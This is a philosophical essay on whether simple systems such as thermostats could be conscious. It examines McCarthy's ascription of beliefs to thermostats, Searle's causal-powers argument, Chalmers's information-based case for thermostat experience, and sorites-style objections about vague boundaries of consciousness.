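# Causal powers, structure and consciousness: can simple systems such as thermostats be ruled out?

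## The thermostat question and the terms it needs

A thermostat keeps a room near a chosen temperature by switching a heater on and off. Philosophers of mind have used it as a test case since the late 1970s because it reacts to its surroundings in a way that loosely resembles sensing and acting, yet hardly anyone believes it has a mind. It has been hard to show that it lacks one. In 1997 the Berkeley philosopher John Searle argued that a thermostat cannot be conscious because it lacks the causal powers of a brain and has too little structure. David Chalmers, then at the University of California, Santa Cruz, replied that the claim about causal powers is true but trivial, and that the claim about structure assumes what is in dispute.

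Consciousness here means subjective experience. A system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system, a phrase Thomas Nagel made famous in his essay "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" The pain someone feels after hitting a thumb with a hammer is an example. A system could be conscious in this sense without thought, language or self-awareness, even if all it ever felt was one faint, unchanging sensation.

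The thermostat matters mostly because it is near the bottom of a scale of complexity that has people near the top. If there is a good reason to deny experience to anything, it ought to apply to a thermostat, and finding that reason would also teach us something about what a brain has that a thermostat lacks.

### How the device works

A traditional thermostat contains a bimetallic strip, made of two metals, usually brass and iron, welded or riveted together. As the room cools, the brass contracts more than the iron and bends the strip towards the brass side (WFIU, 2019). Once the strip has bent far enough, it touches an electrical contact, which completes a circuit and starts the heater. As the room warms, the brass expands more than the iron, the strip moves off the contact, and the heater stops until the room cools again. *Thermostats*, from Explain that Stuff, compares the strip to a bridge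 in the heating circuit that is down when the heat is on and up when it is off.

The strip can bend by any amount, but its position affects the furnace only through whether it is touching the contact. John McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, described a slightly richer version with a margin. It turns the heat off a degree above the chosen temperature, turns it on a degree below, and leaves it as it was in between. Set to 20 degrees, it switches on at 19 and off at 21. At 20 the heat may be on or off, depending on whether the room has been warming or cooling. The device has three temperature zones, and its only possible states are four combinations of zone and heating.

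A causal power is a capacity to bring about a certain kind of effect in suitable conditions. A thermostat's bimetallic strip has the power to close a circuit when it cools, even while nothing is cooling it. Functional organisation is the pattern of cause and effect among a system's inputs, internal states and outputs, whatever the system is made of. Searle (1997), in *Consciousness & the Philosophers*, notes that his own thermostat uses a bimetallic strip, that others use expanding mercury to complete the circuit, and that a person could also watch a thermometer and work the furnace by hand. All three arrangements have the same functional organisation if we describe them only as turning on the heat when it is cold. A more detailed description would distinguish the third, which has a human brain between the thermometer and the switch. That person is conscious, so the question covers only simple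 systems, those with few parts and few internal states, and not everything that could do a thermostat's job.

### McCarthy's three beliefs

The thermostat example began as a puzzle about belief. McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", asked when people may describe a machine in mental terms. He called such a description legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. He ascribed three beliefs to the thermostat (the room is too cold, the room is too hot, the room is OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribed no other beliefs or goals to it. In his account, it has no opinion about whether the heat is on or who won the battle of Waterloo, and no beliefs about its own beliefs.

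McCarthy conceded that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, and that he defended doing so "partly as a provocation" to people who thought such talk sloppy. A problem with his own heating gave him a better example. The upstairs of his house had become too hot, and the question was whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. Neither did; a stuck valve had prevented a controller from shutting off the hot water. Talking about beliefs helped sort the possible faults before anyone opened a panel. McCarthy added that complexity is not the main reason to ascribe beliefs to a system, since a car is more complex than a thermostat, yet it is hard to think of any beliefs to ascribe to it.

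The best-known reply came a year later in Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), which argued against the view that running the right computer program is enough for having a mind. Its main argument was the Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese follows rules for matching symbols and so produces fluent Chinese answers without understanding them. Searle also discussed McCarthy's thermostat. He wrote that a real belief has a content that the world can satisfy or fail to satisfy, and that its owner can hold it strongly or weakly, nervously or dogmatically. He argued that a thermostat is not a candidate for any of this. He added that a science of the mind should explain what distinguishes minds from thermostats and livers, and that a theory on which thermostats have beliefs fails to do this.

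Searle treats the central claim, that people have beliefs and thermostats do not, as one of the facts from which the study of the mind begins. He counts any theory that denies it as refuted. He acknowledges that he asserts the claim "without argument", so he gives readers who don't already accept it no reason to do so.

Searle (1984) retold the story in *Beer Cans & Meat Machines*, one of his Reith Lectures for the BBC. He had once asked McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had, and McCarthy gave him the same three. Searle then promised a decisive refutation of this and several similar claims, but his argument is about programs. He argues that a program consists of formal rules for handling symbols, and that such rules do not give the symbols a meaning. The argument does not directly apply to a bimetallic strip, because the strip runs no program, except in the trivial sense in which, as Searle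 remarks, the pen on his desk runs the program "Stay there".

In his short reply, *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), McCarthy denied having said that telephones, light switches and calculators have beliefs. Searle had left out McCarthy's qualification that the machines be capable of solving problems. McCarthy held that people should ascribe beliefs to a system only when that is the best way to express what they know about it, and that thermostats sometimes qualify. A child who is told that a candle held under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so that it turns off the furnace, understands at once what will happen and why. McCarthy also compared thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1, which a number system should include even though nobody needs a number system to deal with an empty set or a single object.

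### Intrinsic and observer-relative

Searle could accept everything about the candle without changing his position, because much of his philosophy depends on a distinction between intrinsic and observer-relative features. A thing has its intrinsic features regardless of how anyone uses or interprets it, and has its observer-relative features only because someone uses or interprets it in a certain way. For example, in his exchange with Chalmers (1997), the rings in a tree trunk are information about the tree's age only to someone who can read them. In 1980 Searle used a similar idea to explain why people talk of thermostats as having beliefs. People make tools to serve their purposes, so they find it natural to describe the tools in terms of purposes. Whether something actually has a mind cannot depend on this habit of description, or else anyone could make a hurricane mental, or a neighbour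 non-mental, by deciding to treat it that way.

By 1997 he had extended the point to the device itself, writing that something is a thermostat only to someone who can interpret it or use it as one. Chalmers rejected the extension in a reply on his website, holding that whether a system has a given functional organisation is a matter of objective fact. Each has a point about a simple device such as a metal strip. The strip's purpose of keeping the room comfortable depends on people, but it bends when it cools, and closes a circuit when it bends, however anyone interprets it.

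Searle and McCarthy disagree about whether there is a further fact about what a system believes once everyone agrees on the most useful description of it. Searle thinks there plainly is. McCarthy suspected that mental descriptions are never logically required, even for humans. On that view, people and thermostats differ in how many such descriptions apply to them and how much those descriptions explain.

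### Why experience is a separate question

Experience, by contrast, is intrinsic where it exists, so whether a thermostat feels anything does not depend on whether it is useful to say so. McCarthy's test therefore cannot settle whether a thermostat is conscious, and he did not offer it for that purpose. He proposed ascribing mental qualities one at a time instead of bundling them into a single concept of mind. In a later draft, McCarthy (1983) warned that asking whether each machine has a mind, yes or no, would only end the discussion early.

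Whether a system has beliefs and whether it is conscious can also have different answers. Chalmers distinguishes a strong sense of many mental words, which requires consciousness, from a weak sense, which does not. Subliminal perception, for example, is perception only in the weak sense. If "belief" has a weak sense too, a thermostat might have beliefs and feel nothing. Conversely, a creature might feel warmth without having any belief about it, as one might suppose a very young infant does.

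Searle ties belief and consciousness more closely. In his 1997 review he holds that only systems capable of consciousness can have any psychology at all, and that people's unconscious beliefs count as mental because they could have been conscious. If he is right, a thermostat with no capacity for consciousness has no beliefs, but a thermostat with no beliefs might still have experiences. His 1980 assertion that thermostats have no beliefs therefore does not settle whether they have experiences, and he needed a separate argument to show that they do not.

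He made one in the dispute over Chalmers's book *The Conscious Mind* (1996), which includes a section on what it might be like to be a thermostat. Searle's review appeared in the *New York Review of Books* on 6 March 1997, and the magazine printed Chalmers's letter and Searle's reply on 15 May.

Much of the heated disagreement in that exchange was about panpsychism, the view that some degree of consciousness exists throughout nature. Searle took Chalmers to be committed to it, and Chalmers answered that he had explored the view but remained agnostic. The thermostat question is narrower, because if thermostats had experience and stones had none, panpsychism would be false. Chalmers did think, though, that anyone who attributed experience to thermostats would have trouble stopping there.

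### Three senses of "ruled out"

To say that a conscious thermostat is ruled out may mean any of three things, and they call for different kinds of support.

It may mean that the idea is logically impossible because it contradicts itself, as "a triangle with four sides" does. Searle writes in the review that supposing a thermostat could be conscious is not self-contradictory, and Chalmers agrees. Since there is no contradiction, nobody can settle the question by analysing the words "thermostat" and "conscious".

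Calling something impossible may mean that the laws of nature forbid it. A perpetual motion machine, for example, involves no contradiction, but physics does not allow one. Bridging laws state which physical or organisational conditions go with which experiences. A conscious thermostat would be impossible in this sense if those laws linked no experience to a thermostat's conditions. Chalmers thinks that a being with a human functional organisation and no consciousness is logically possible but cannot exist in the actual world, because a law connects that organisation with consciousness.

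Or it may mean only that the idea is too improbable to take seriously. No law of physics prevents all three hundred passengers on a train from sharing a birthday, but no one would plan for it. Unlike the other senses, this one depends on the available evidence. A discovery could make an idea we dismiss today seem more probable, whereas a law of nature holds whether or not anyone has found it.

Searle's claims fall under the second and third senses, and he moves between them without saying so. He treats conscious thermostats as something nature does not permit when he writes that anything able to cause consciousness must have powers at least equal to the minimum by which brains do it, and that what thermostats do comes nowhere near this. His remark to Chalmers that "we know too much about how the world works" to treat panpsychism as a scientific hypothesis is a judgement of probability, as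 is his description of conscious thermostats as science fiction.

The claim that the laws of nature rule out a conscious thermostat is much harder to defend than the claim that one is improbable. To defend the first, Searle has to identify a condition that those laws make necessary for consciousness and show that the thermostat fails it, yet by his own account nobody knows in detail how brains produce consciousness. The claim about probability needs no law, only a reason for starting with low odds or some evidence that lowers them. Searle points out that certain living things with nervous systems are the only systems known to be conscious. Chalmers objects that this is grounds for agnosticism about other systems, not for denying that they are conscious. That is a fair answer to anyone who claims to have shown that thermostats cannot be conscious, but it has less force against someone who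 claims only that it is very unlikely, since one can have good reason to think so without proof.

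## The argument from ever simpler systems

In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers (1996) gave positive reasons for taking the idea of a conscious thermostat seriously, beyond the lack of a disproof. The main one is based on a series of systems that begins with people and ends with thermostats. Each system lacks something the previous one had, and he finds no step at which experience obviously has to stop.

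He makes much the same argument in his *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"* Lloyd had proposed studying consciousness through very small connectionist networks, which are made of simple units that pass signals to one another. Chalmers replied, partly as a tease, that Lloyd had stopped too soon. A thermostat also takes an input, transforms it and produces an output, and if we can learn something about consciousness from a network of five units, we should be able to learn something from a single unit.

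### Down the series

Chalmers sees little reason to doubt that dogs are conscious, although they cannot report their experiences as people can. He concludes that experience does not require the ability to report it. Few people would dispute this step, since babies cannot report their experiences either.

A dog may also be unable to introspect, or think about its own mental states. Some philosophers hold that a mental state is conscious only if its owner has a further thought about being in that state. Lloyd objected that the further thought would need another thought to make it conscious, and so on forever. Chalmers replies that the further thought could itself be unconscious, but he thinks the view describes reflection better than it describes plain experience. We seem to experience the edges of our visual field without thinking about those experiences. A defender of the view would deny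 this, so the example persuades only people who already find the view implausible.

A mouse probably has little sense of self, but Chalmers suspects that people who doubt mice are conscious often confuse experience with self-consciousness. A mouse's perception works somewhat like ours, with less information. He finds it natural to suppose that every visual distinction a mouse can make and use corresponds to a difference in what it experiences, though he admits that nobody can prove this.

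A fly also lacks a rich set of concepts. (In the book, Chalmers goes down through lizards, fish and slugs instead.) Perhaps a fly could see something move without classifying it as anything. Chalmers asks what is left that also seems essential to human experience. Taking colour vision as his example, he answers that the visual system makes certain discriminations and makes the results available to the whole system for controlling behaviour. He thinks very simple systems can do this. But colour information in a person is available for speech, memory, planning and movement, whereas the strip in a thermostat works only one switch. If wide availability is what matters, a thermostat has almost none of it.

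The next system, a small network, has lost nearly everything an animal has, but it can still store several pieces of information on top of one another in the same units. Lloyd thought this overlap resembled the richness of human experience, in which someone looking at a Tudor cottage takes in many aspects of it at once. A thermostat lacks the overlap. To show that experience could occur without it, Chalmers imagines a traumatised creature that can distinguish only hot from cold. It would still feel something. The example is a good way to show that an experience can be very simple, but the creature presumably still has a brain, so the example does not show that a simple experience can occur in a simple system.

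Chalmers also gives a reason to doubt that experience stops somewhere above the thermostat. If it stopped abruptly, one animal would have fairly complex experiences and another, only slightly simpler, would have none, which he finds unlikely. If it faded sooner than perception did, some animals would perceive a great deal and experience hardly any of it, which he finds strange. The remaining possibility is that experience gets simpler in step with perception and disappears only when perception cannot get any simpler, at about the level of a thermostat.

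In the commentary on Lloyd, Chalmers responds to the objection that thermostats aren't complex enough to be conscious. He argues that complexity matters only through the role it plays. Life, for example, requires complexity because adaptation and reproduction require it. If consciousness requires complexity, it must be for some further function that the complexity makes possible, and he has trouble finding one that experience clearly needs. It is reasonable to ask for such an explanation, but people could tell that animals were more complex than pebbles, and were right to doubt that pebbles were alive, long before they knew what the complexity did.

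*Consciousness as a Biological Phenomenon*, which discusses Chalmers's series, treats consciousness as an adaptation for dealing with the problems of living. On that view, the line between conscious and non-conscious systems falls between the fly and the network.

### Information with two aspects

If a thermostat has experience for the same reason a fish does, the two must have something relevant in common, and Chalmers proposes that it is information. He takes the term from Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication, where information is a selection from a set of possible states. A state in a set of *n* carries log₂ *n* bits, so a state in a set of two carries one bit and a state in a set of three carries about 1.6. Chalmers cares less about these amounts than about how the states in a set resemble and differ from one another.

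Physical objects carry information, in his sense, when differences in their states make a difference to something else. A light switch can stop at any of infinitely many positions, but the light stays on until the switch is about a third of the way down and is off below that, so the switch has only two states that affect the light. Likewise, the thermostat's strip has only two states that affect the furnace.

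Experiences also have this kind of structure. Simple colour experiences vary along three dimensions, so each has a place in a three-dimensional space. Chalmers argues that states of the visual cortex must vary in a matching way, because people can report and act on all these differences. The same set of information states is therefore found in both the brain and experience. According to his double-aspect principle, which generalises from such cases, every experience realises an information state that the brain also realises physically. At least some of the information that physical systems realise also has an experiential aspect.

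Chalmers's other main support for the principle is the way people talk about experience. The processes that lead someone to say "I see red" have access only to a position in the space of colours, not to the wavelength of the light or the firing of particular neurons. So a person asked how red differs from green can say little more than that they are different. If information explains why we make such judgements about experience, Chalmers suggests, it may also be the basis of experience. But a thermostat makes no judgements about its experience, so this consideration supports the principle much less for thermostats than for people.

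Chalmers leaves open which physical information has an experiential aspect. On the unconstrained version of the principle, all of it does. He finds information wherever there is causation, so this version leads to panpsychism. A rock, for example, realises information when it expands and contracts, and an electron realises information in its different states. On the constrained version, only information that meets some further condition has an experiential aspect. Panpsychism does not follow from this version, because many things might not meet the condition.

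He considers several conditions without settling on one. The information that corresponds to human experience seems to be whatever is directly available for the overall control of behaviour, but he thinks this is too vague for a basic law, and it can be applied only to something already identified as a person or a brain. Perhaps the information must be amplified, so that it has large effects later on, but plenty of amplified information does not seem to be conscious. Perhaps only certain kinds of causation count, such as active ones.

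A constraint would not necessarily exclude thermostats. Chalmers's intuition was that there may well be one, but that thermostats might satisfy it. He was more bothered by the number of experiences that the unconstrained version would imply in a single brain. There are many slightly different ways to divide up a brain's causal pathways, and each might come with its own set of experiences.

### What it might be like

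The thermostat in Chalmers's book has three information states, which lead to heating, cooling or no action. If each has an experiential aspect, the thermostat has three experiences that differ from one another but have no further structure. Chalmers compares them to a visual field that is all black, all white or all grey, but says even this is too rich, because a visual field has dimensions and the colours have a rich character. The thermostat's experiences would be simpler than any human experience, and we could no more imagine them than a blind person can imagine sight. A plain strip that only opens and closes a contact would have two information states by his count.

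He asks readers to imagine that a thermostat has only an "unarticulated 'flash' of experience", not thought, intelligence or a sense of self. He does not know whether a thermostat that stayed in one state would feel anything, or whether experience requires some activity. He also allows that simple systems might have only some more basic property from which experiences are built, rather than experiences themselves.

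This describes what would follow if the unconstrained version were true. Chalmers was agnostic about panpsychism, and wrote in the book that the issue was "very much open". He also thought it more likely than not that the key to a fundamental theory of consciousness lay outside the double-aspect view. He repeated both points in his web reply to Searle, and added that he was neutral between the constrained and unconstrained versions.

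Searle, who thought panpsychism absurd, did not accept this account of the book's argument, and in his exchange with Chalmers he called the claim of agnosticism "astonishing". He read the book as arguing that consciousness arises from functional organisation, that it does so because of information, and that everything contains information, which together imply that everything is conscious. He asked why someone who did not support panpsychism would devote a section to the conscious life of thermostats. He also quoted the book's statement that thermostats are "really no different from brains here".

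Chalmers answered that Searle had overlooked the words "at least some", which appear two sentences after the passage Searle quoted and leave room for the constrained version. The book supports Chalmers on this. The sentence about brains also means less than it seems to when quoted alone. Chalmers was discussing the complaint that we understand thermostats too well to need consciousness to explain them, and he meant that the same would be true of brains if we understood them completely. But Searle had reason to see enthusiasm for panpsychism in the book. Chalmers was undecided but sympathetic, writing that the view can become "surprisingly satisfying" on reflection and offering several considerations in its favour, including that a fundamental property ought to be widespread, as mass is.

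### Heaps and hairs

A series of small steps can lead to a false conclusion even if none of the steps looks wrong. Removing one grain from a heap of sand seems to leave a heap, but if it always did, a single grain would be a heap. This is the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. Dinis (2017), in *Old and new approaches to the Sorites paradox*, explains that the paradox arises with vague words, which have borderline cases and no sharp boundaries. "Tall" is one such word, because we may know someone's exact height and still not know whether they are tall.

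If "conscious" is vague in this way, our failure to find where experience stops is no evidence that it continues down to thermostats. Similar reasoning would show that a man with no hair isn't bald. The series is also less gradual than removing grains from a heap. A fly has many thousands of neurons and Chalmers's example of a network has five units, so even someone who accepts that small differences never matter could object to the step from one to the other.

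Chalmers anticipated the comparison with baldness. We can leave it undecided exactly when a man becomes bald, because once we know how many hairs he has, the only question left is how to use the word. Chalmers finds it much less plausible that there could be no fact about whether a system is conscious, especially given his view that facts about experience do not consist of more basic facts. If there is always such a fact, the boundary would have to be sharp, so that a system with *n* elements would feel nothing and one with *n* + 1 would feel something, and any particular *n* seems arbitrary. He grants that experience could begin at such a point but claims that a theory without one is simpler.

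Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, gives four options: nothing is conscious, everything is, there is a sharp line, or some cases are indeterminate. His argument against a sharp line is that most scientific theories tie consciousness to something that comes in degrees, such as how widely a brain shares information. A gradual change can still produce a sudden one, as when water freezes, but many of water's properties change together at that point, and he finds no such moment across the animal kingdom or in a child's development. If consciousness could switch on while little else changed, we would also lose our usual means of detecting it.

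Alternatively, the first experience might be so slight that it makes hardly any difference. Schwitzgebel finds it hard to identify an animal with so little experience. A lizard or a snail can sense a good deal, so if it is conscious at all, it presumably experiences more than the bare minimum. He notes that this reasoning leads Chalmers down to the thermostat.

These are good reasons to think a sharp line unlikely, but they do not rule one out. Chalmers himself believes in bridging laws and wonders whether they might contain constants that have no further explanation. A threshold could be such a constant.

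Schwitzgebel opts for indeterminacy, but borderline consciousness seems impossible to imagine, since even a very faint experience is an experience. In *Vagueness and Zombies*, Simon argues that there can be no borderline cases. He holds that we can always show a competent speaker what makes a case borderline, and that we cannot do this for consciousness if we can conceive of zombies, creatures physically like us that have no experience. Schwitzgebel replies that people who try to imagine a borderline case are trying to imagine what it is like to be in a state that is not definitely like anything, so they are bound to fail whether or not such states exist.

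A comparison with life makes his position easier to accept. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*, a review of a book by the philosopher Michael Tye, points out that many people in the nineteenth century would have denied that anything could be borderline alive, because they thought a thing either had a vital force or lacked it. Biologists gave up the idea of a vital force, and viruses now count as borderline cases. The belief that consciousness must be all or nothing could rest on a similar mistake. Chalmers would reject the parallel because he thinks experience is something over and above the physical facts. So whether the boundary can be vague depends on this larger disagreement, which the series of ever simpler systems cannot settle.

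There may also be a boundary that nobody can find. *Borderline consciousness, phenomenal consciousness, and artificial consciousness* (Chin, 2015) describes a theory on which vague words have precise boundaries but we can never know where they are. If that is true of "conscious", we should expect to be unable to find the boundary.

If the boundary between conscious and nonconscious systems is vague or unknowable, Searle could rule out thermostats without saying where it lies. But a vague boundary would be awkward for him, because Schwitzgebel lists him, along with Chalmers, among the philosophers who reject borderline consciousness.

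Panpsychism does not get rid of boundaries altogether either. Tye adopts it because he thinks consciousness must be sharp and can find no natural place for a line. But he also holds that rocks and trees are not conscious as wholes, even though their smallest parts are, and a reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that his condition for a conscious whole is vague. Chalmers has a similar problem. Only the unconstrained version of his principle avoids a cut-off entirely, and that version implies that one head contains countless experiences. If he adds a constraint that comes in degrees, such as amplification, he has to say how much is enough, which is the question he hoped to avoid. A constraint that marked a difference in kind would not have this problem, but he did not have one to offer.

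### Losing several capacities at once

A table with six legs will still stand if it loses any one of them, but not if it loses all six. Similarly, experience might survive the loss of any one capacity in the series but not the loss of all of them.

This objection is somewhat weaker against the series because the losses are cumulative. If a fly is conscious, a system can have experience while lacking report, introspection and a rich set of concepts all at once. But many people are less sure about flies than about dogs, and a fly still has several senses, some ability to learn, and a body to coordinate. The step to a small network removes all of these together. Chalmers gives no example of a system that lacks them all and is known to have experience, and it is hard to see how he could.

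Perhaps experience requires enough of these capacities, and it doesn't much matter which. Chalmers says that anyone who finds a conscious thermostat crazy should explain why, and he presumes that the explanation would name a property that thermostats lack and experience obviously requires. If what matters is a combination, there may be no single property to name, just as no particular hair makes the difference between being bald and not. A mouse could then be conscious and a thermostat not, even though each capacity on the list is missing in some conscious creature. Thermostats could fall short in this way, but nobody has shown that experience depends on such a combination.

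## Searle's causal-powers argument and the charge of triviality

Searle started at the top of the scale, with brains, rather than looking for the step at which experience stops. He argued from what brains do to what anything else would need to be conscious. He first used the argument in 1980, against the idea that a computer could have a mind just by running the right program. He returned to it in 1997, when Chalmers asked what thermostats lack.

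### The argument in 1980 and 1997

The abstract of *Minds, Brains, and Programs* sets out five propositions. They concern intentionality, the feature of mental states that makes them about something, as a belief that it is raining is about the weather. Slightly shortened, Searle's propositions are:

1. Intentionality in people and animals is a product of causal features of the brain. That is, certain brain processes are sufficient for it.
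2. Running a computer program is never by itself sufficient for intentionality.
3. So the explanation of how the brain produces intentionality cannot be that it runs a program. (From 1 and 2.)
4. So whatever else can produce intentionality needs causal powers equal to the brain's. (From 1.)
5. So nobody could create intentionality artificially just by designing programs. They would have to duplicate the causal powers of the human brain. (From 2 and 4.)

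Searle takes the first proposition to be an empirical fact and spends most of the article on the second. He supports the second with the Chinese room, where a man runs the program by hand and still understands no Chinese. He gives no separate argument for the fourth proposition, the causal-powers claim, because he means it to be "a trivial consequence" of the first.

The word "equal" asks for too much. Brains control breathing as well as producing beliefs, and a machine could presumably have beliefs without being able to work a pair of lungs. In his 1997 review Searle asks only for the relevant powers, and only for the minimum. His subject is now consciousness, but the argument has the same form:

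1. Brains cause consciousness.
2. They do so by means of specific neurobiological structures and functions, which scientists understand only imperfectly.
3. So brains have enough causal power to get them over the threshold of consciousness.
4. So anything else that can cause consciousness must have relevant causal powers at least equal to the minimum by which brains do it.

He again calls the last step trivial, this time "a trivial logical consequence of what we know about nature".

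Chalmers and Searle (1997), in *Consciousness and the Philosophers*, agree on the first premise. Chalmers complains that Searle repeats it like a mantra, but he finds it compatible with everything in his own book, provided nobody takes it to mean that only brains cause consciousness. He doesn't dispute the last step either. They disagree about what comes next. The four steps don't mention thermostats, so to reach a conclusion about them Searle needs the further premise that a thermostat lacks the minimum power.

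### What the claim allows

Searle has often had to explain that he does not think only biological brains can have minds. In the review he allows that someone might build an artificial brain from silicon chips or vacuum tubes, and in the exchange with Chalmers he compares this to building an artificial heart that pumps blood. In 1980 he wrote that Martians might have intentionality even if their brains were made of different stuff. He compared this to the question of whether something with a different chemistry from chlorophyll could photosynthesize. In 1990 the biologist John Maynard Smith, reviewing a book by Roger Penrose, wrote that Searle thought a computer would not be conscious because it was made of transistors. Searle wrote to the magazine that this was "not my view at all".

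Searle holds that whether a material has the necessary causal powers is an empirical question, to be settled separately for each material. In his response to the commentaries on the 1980 article, he wrote that one could test whether surgeons repairing a damaged brain could duplicate the electrochemical basis of intentionality in silicon. He thought it evident that water pipes and toilet paper lack the necessary powers, but he called this an empirical claim too.

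It is not clear how we would test whether a material has the right causal powers. Suppose that surgeons replace some damaged tissue with silicon and the patient reports seeing as well as before. Searle would not treat the report as decisive, because he thinks a machine could behave just like a conscious person and feel nothing. He says we ascribe minds to dogs and apes because we cannot make sense of their behaviour otherwise and because we can see that they are made of similar stuff to ourselves. In the silicon case, the patient's behaviour would count in favour of consciousness and the difference in material would count against it, and Searle does not explain how to weigh the two.

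The neuropsychologist John Marshall raised much the same difficulty in 1980. He asked how Searle could know that he had built a mind out of silicon unless he had an abstract description of what that mind shared with one made of carbon. Searle had no such description, and by his own account nobody else did.

### Two ways to identify a power

In the exchange, Chalmers called the claim about causal powers "true, but trivial and entirely unhelpful". Searle had already called it trivial himself, so the more important question is whether a trivial claim can help to exclude anything. That depends on how we identify the power in question.

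One way to define the power is by its effect, as the capacity to cause consciousness, whatever it is about the system that provides it. The causal-powers claim then means that anything able to cause consciousness has the capacity to cause it, which would be true even if brains had nothing to do with consciousness. A panpsychist can accept this and add that thermostats have the capacity too. Saying that a thermostat lacks this power means that it cannot produce experience, but Searle can't use that as a reason because it is the conclusion he wants to reach.

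The other way to specify the power is by the mechanism that produces the effect. The power then consists of the physical properties by which brains cause consciousness, perhaps a particular kind of signalling among neurons. A thermostat has no neurons, so the claim now excludes it. But the claim no longer follows from the fact that brains cause consciousness. Lightning can start a forest fire, but that doesn't mean every forest fire needs something with the electrical properties of lightning, since a dropped match can also start one.

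Two philosophers argued over this point soon after Searle's article appeared. Whitmer defended Searle in *Intentionality, Artificial Intelligence and the Causal Powers of the Brain*, arguing that something can have the same causal powers as a human brain only if its parts can work in the same mechanistic way as the brain's parts, or in an analogous way. Because these parts affect one another through biochemical electrical currents, he concluded that another system could have the same intentional states only if its parts interacted electrically in an analogous way.

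Eudaly, in *Response*, objected that this argument is invalid because the brain's powers could be sufficient to produce intentional states without being necessary. Whitmer can conclude only that an artificial system that worked in the same electrochemical way as brains would have intentional states. Nothing follows about systems that work differently, so the argument does not rule any system out.

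Whitmer also thought his own condition might be too conservative, and that a system whose parts interacted magnetically or optically could have the right powers as well. That makes it hard to say what the condition rules out. A thermostat works by closing an electrical circuit, which resembles what a neuron does in some ways but not others. We can't tell whether the resemblance is close enough without knowing which similarities matter for producing a mind.

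Eudaly's objection does not apply to Searle if Searle identifies the power by its effect, because the inference is then valid. But it is valid only because its conclusion has so little content. MacQueen (1990), in *Not a trivial consequence*, disputed Searle's description of the step, and Searle (1990), in *The causal powers of the brain*, subtitled his reply "The necessity of sufficiency". The subtitle fits the reading on which the power is identified by its effect, since whatever produces an effect must have powers sufficient to produce it, and everyone can agree to that without knowing what those powers are.

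Searle seems to use both readings. In his exchange with Chalmers, he writes that thermostats, rocks and electrons are not even candidates to have anything remotely like the brain's processes, or any processes with equivalent causal powers. The first claim is about mechanism and is plainly correct, but the second is about the effect, which is the point in dispute. Because he gives them as alternatives in a single sentence, the truth of the first makes the second look better supported than it is.

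Searle did something similar in 1980, in his response to Marshall. He granted that the claim that thermostats have no beliefs could turn out to be false, like any empirical claim. He wrote that someone would need to discover, say, that "by some miracle thermostats had nervous systems" that could support a mental life. This requirement is odd, because he does not ask for a nervous system in Martians or in an artificial brain made of vacuum tubes. If those could have the power without neurons, the absence of neurons cannot be what disqualifies a thermostat.

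In the review, Searle also points out that "thermostat" does not name a type of physical object, since all sorts of mechanisms can respond to temperature and switch something on. He concludes that there is nothing to look for in thermostats as a class. He is right that they share no mechanism, but on his own view systems with quite different mechanisms can have the same causal power. His point also doesn't settle the matter for a particular thermostat. The bimetallic strip on someone's wall is a definite physical object, and we can ask whether it has the relevant power.

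### The diesel engine

Searle illustrates the claim with an engine. He writes that a diesel engine must have at least the same power output as his petrol engine to drive his car as fast. This is also close to trivial, but it is useful because an engineer could use it to reject an underpowered engine without putting it in the car.

To see why, suppose that the car has to overcome a total resistance of 500 newtons from the air and the road at a steady 30 metres per second, or 108 kilometres an hour. The power it needs at the wheels is the force multiplied by the speed:

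500 N × 30 m/s = 15,000 W = 15 kW

An engineer can measure an engine's output on a test bench by loading the shaft and multiplying its torque by its rate of rotation. If a lawnmower engine delivers 3 kilowatts, it cannot keep the car at that speed, whatever fuel it burns and however it works inside.

We can therefore identify an engine's power without referring to its mechanism or its effect on the car, because very different engines have this quantity in common and we can measure it without watching the car move. A law of physics connects the quantity to the car's speed, and we can use that law to work out how much power is enough for a given speed.

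Searle's language suggests that he has something like this in mind for consciousness. He writes of a "threshold", "minimal powers" and powers "at least equal" to those of the brain, as though there were a scale with brains above some mark and thermostats far below it. If there were such a scale, he could allow that silicon brains might be conscious and exclude thermostats on the same grounds, and nobody could accuse him of triviality or of prejudice in favour of neurons.

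But Searle doesn't say what the scale measures. He names no property that corresponds to an engine's power in kilowatts, and no law relating the amount of that property to experience. In his letter, Chalmers asks which of the brain's properties enable it to cause consciousness, and what the relevant causal laws are. The engine comparison depends on both, and Chalmers is right that Searle supplies neither. Without them, saying that a thermostat falls below the threshold is like saying that an engine is too weak for a car without having measured the engine's power, knowing how power relates to speed, or being able to test the car.

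We can tell without testing it that a clockwork motor from a toy will not drive a car, because we know what moves cars and we know that a toy motor has very little of it. Searle thinks it is just as obvious that a thermostat is not conscious. He may be right that it is not, but the engine comparison does not give him the same grounds for saying so.

### Dormitive virtue

Molière made fun of explanations that only name a power. At the end of his play *Le Malade imaginaire* (1673), doctors examining a candidate for their profession in mock Latin ask him why opium puts people to sleep. He answers that it has a dormitive virtue, meaning a power to cause sleep, and they congratulate him. Philosophers have since used "dormitive virtue" for an explanation that merely repeats what it is supposed to explain.

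To say that brains cause consciousness because they have the power to cause it would be an explanation of this kind. Searle does not offer it as an explanation, and he says repeatedly that the explanation has to come from neurobiology and that nobody has it yet. The comparison is more damaging to his claim about thermostats. Saying that a thermostat cannot be conscious because it lacks the causal powers is no better than saying that chalk does not put people to sleep because it has no dormitive virtue.

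The best defence of Searle is that the candidate's answer had some merit. Opium puts people to sleep because of something in the opium, not because of what they expect of it or when they take it. Once we know that, we can look for the ingredient responsible. In the early nineteenth century the German pharmacist Friedrich Sertürner isolated morphine by separating opium into its components and feeding them to dogs to see which made them drowsy. In 1973 researchers found the brain receptors it acts on. For well over a century, then, people knew that morphine had the power to cause sleep but had little idea how it worked.

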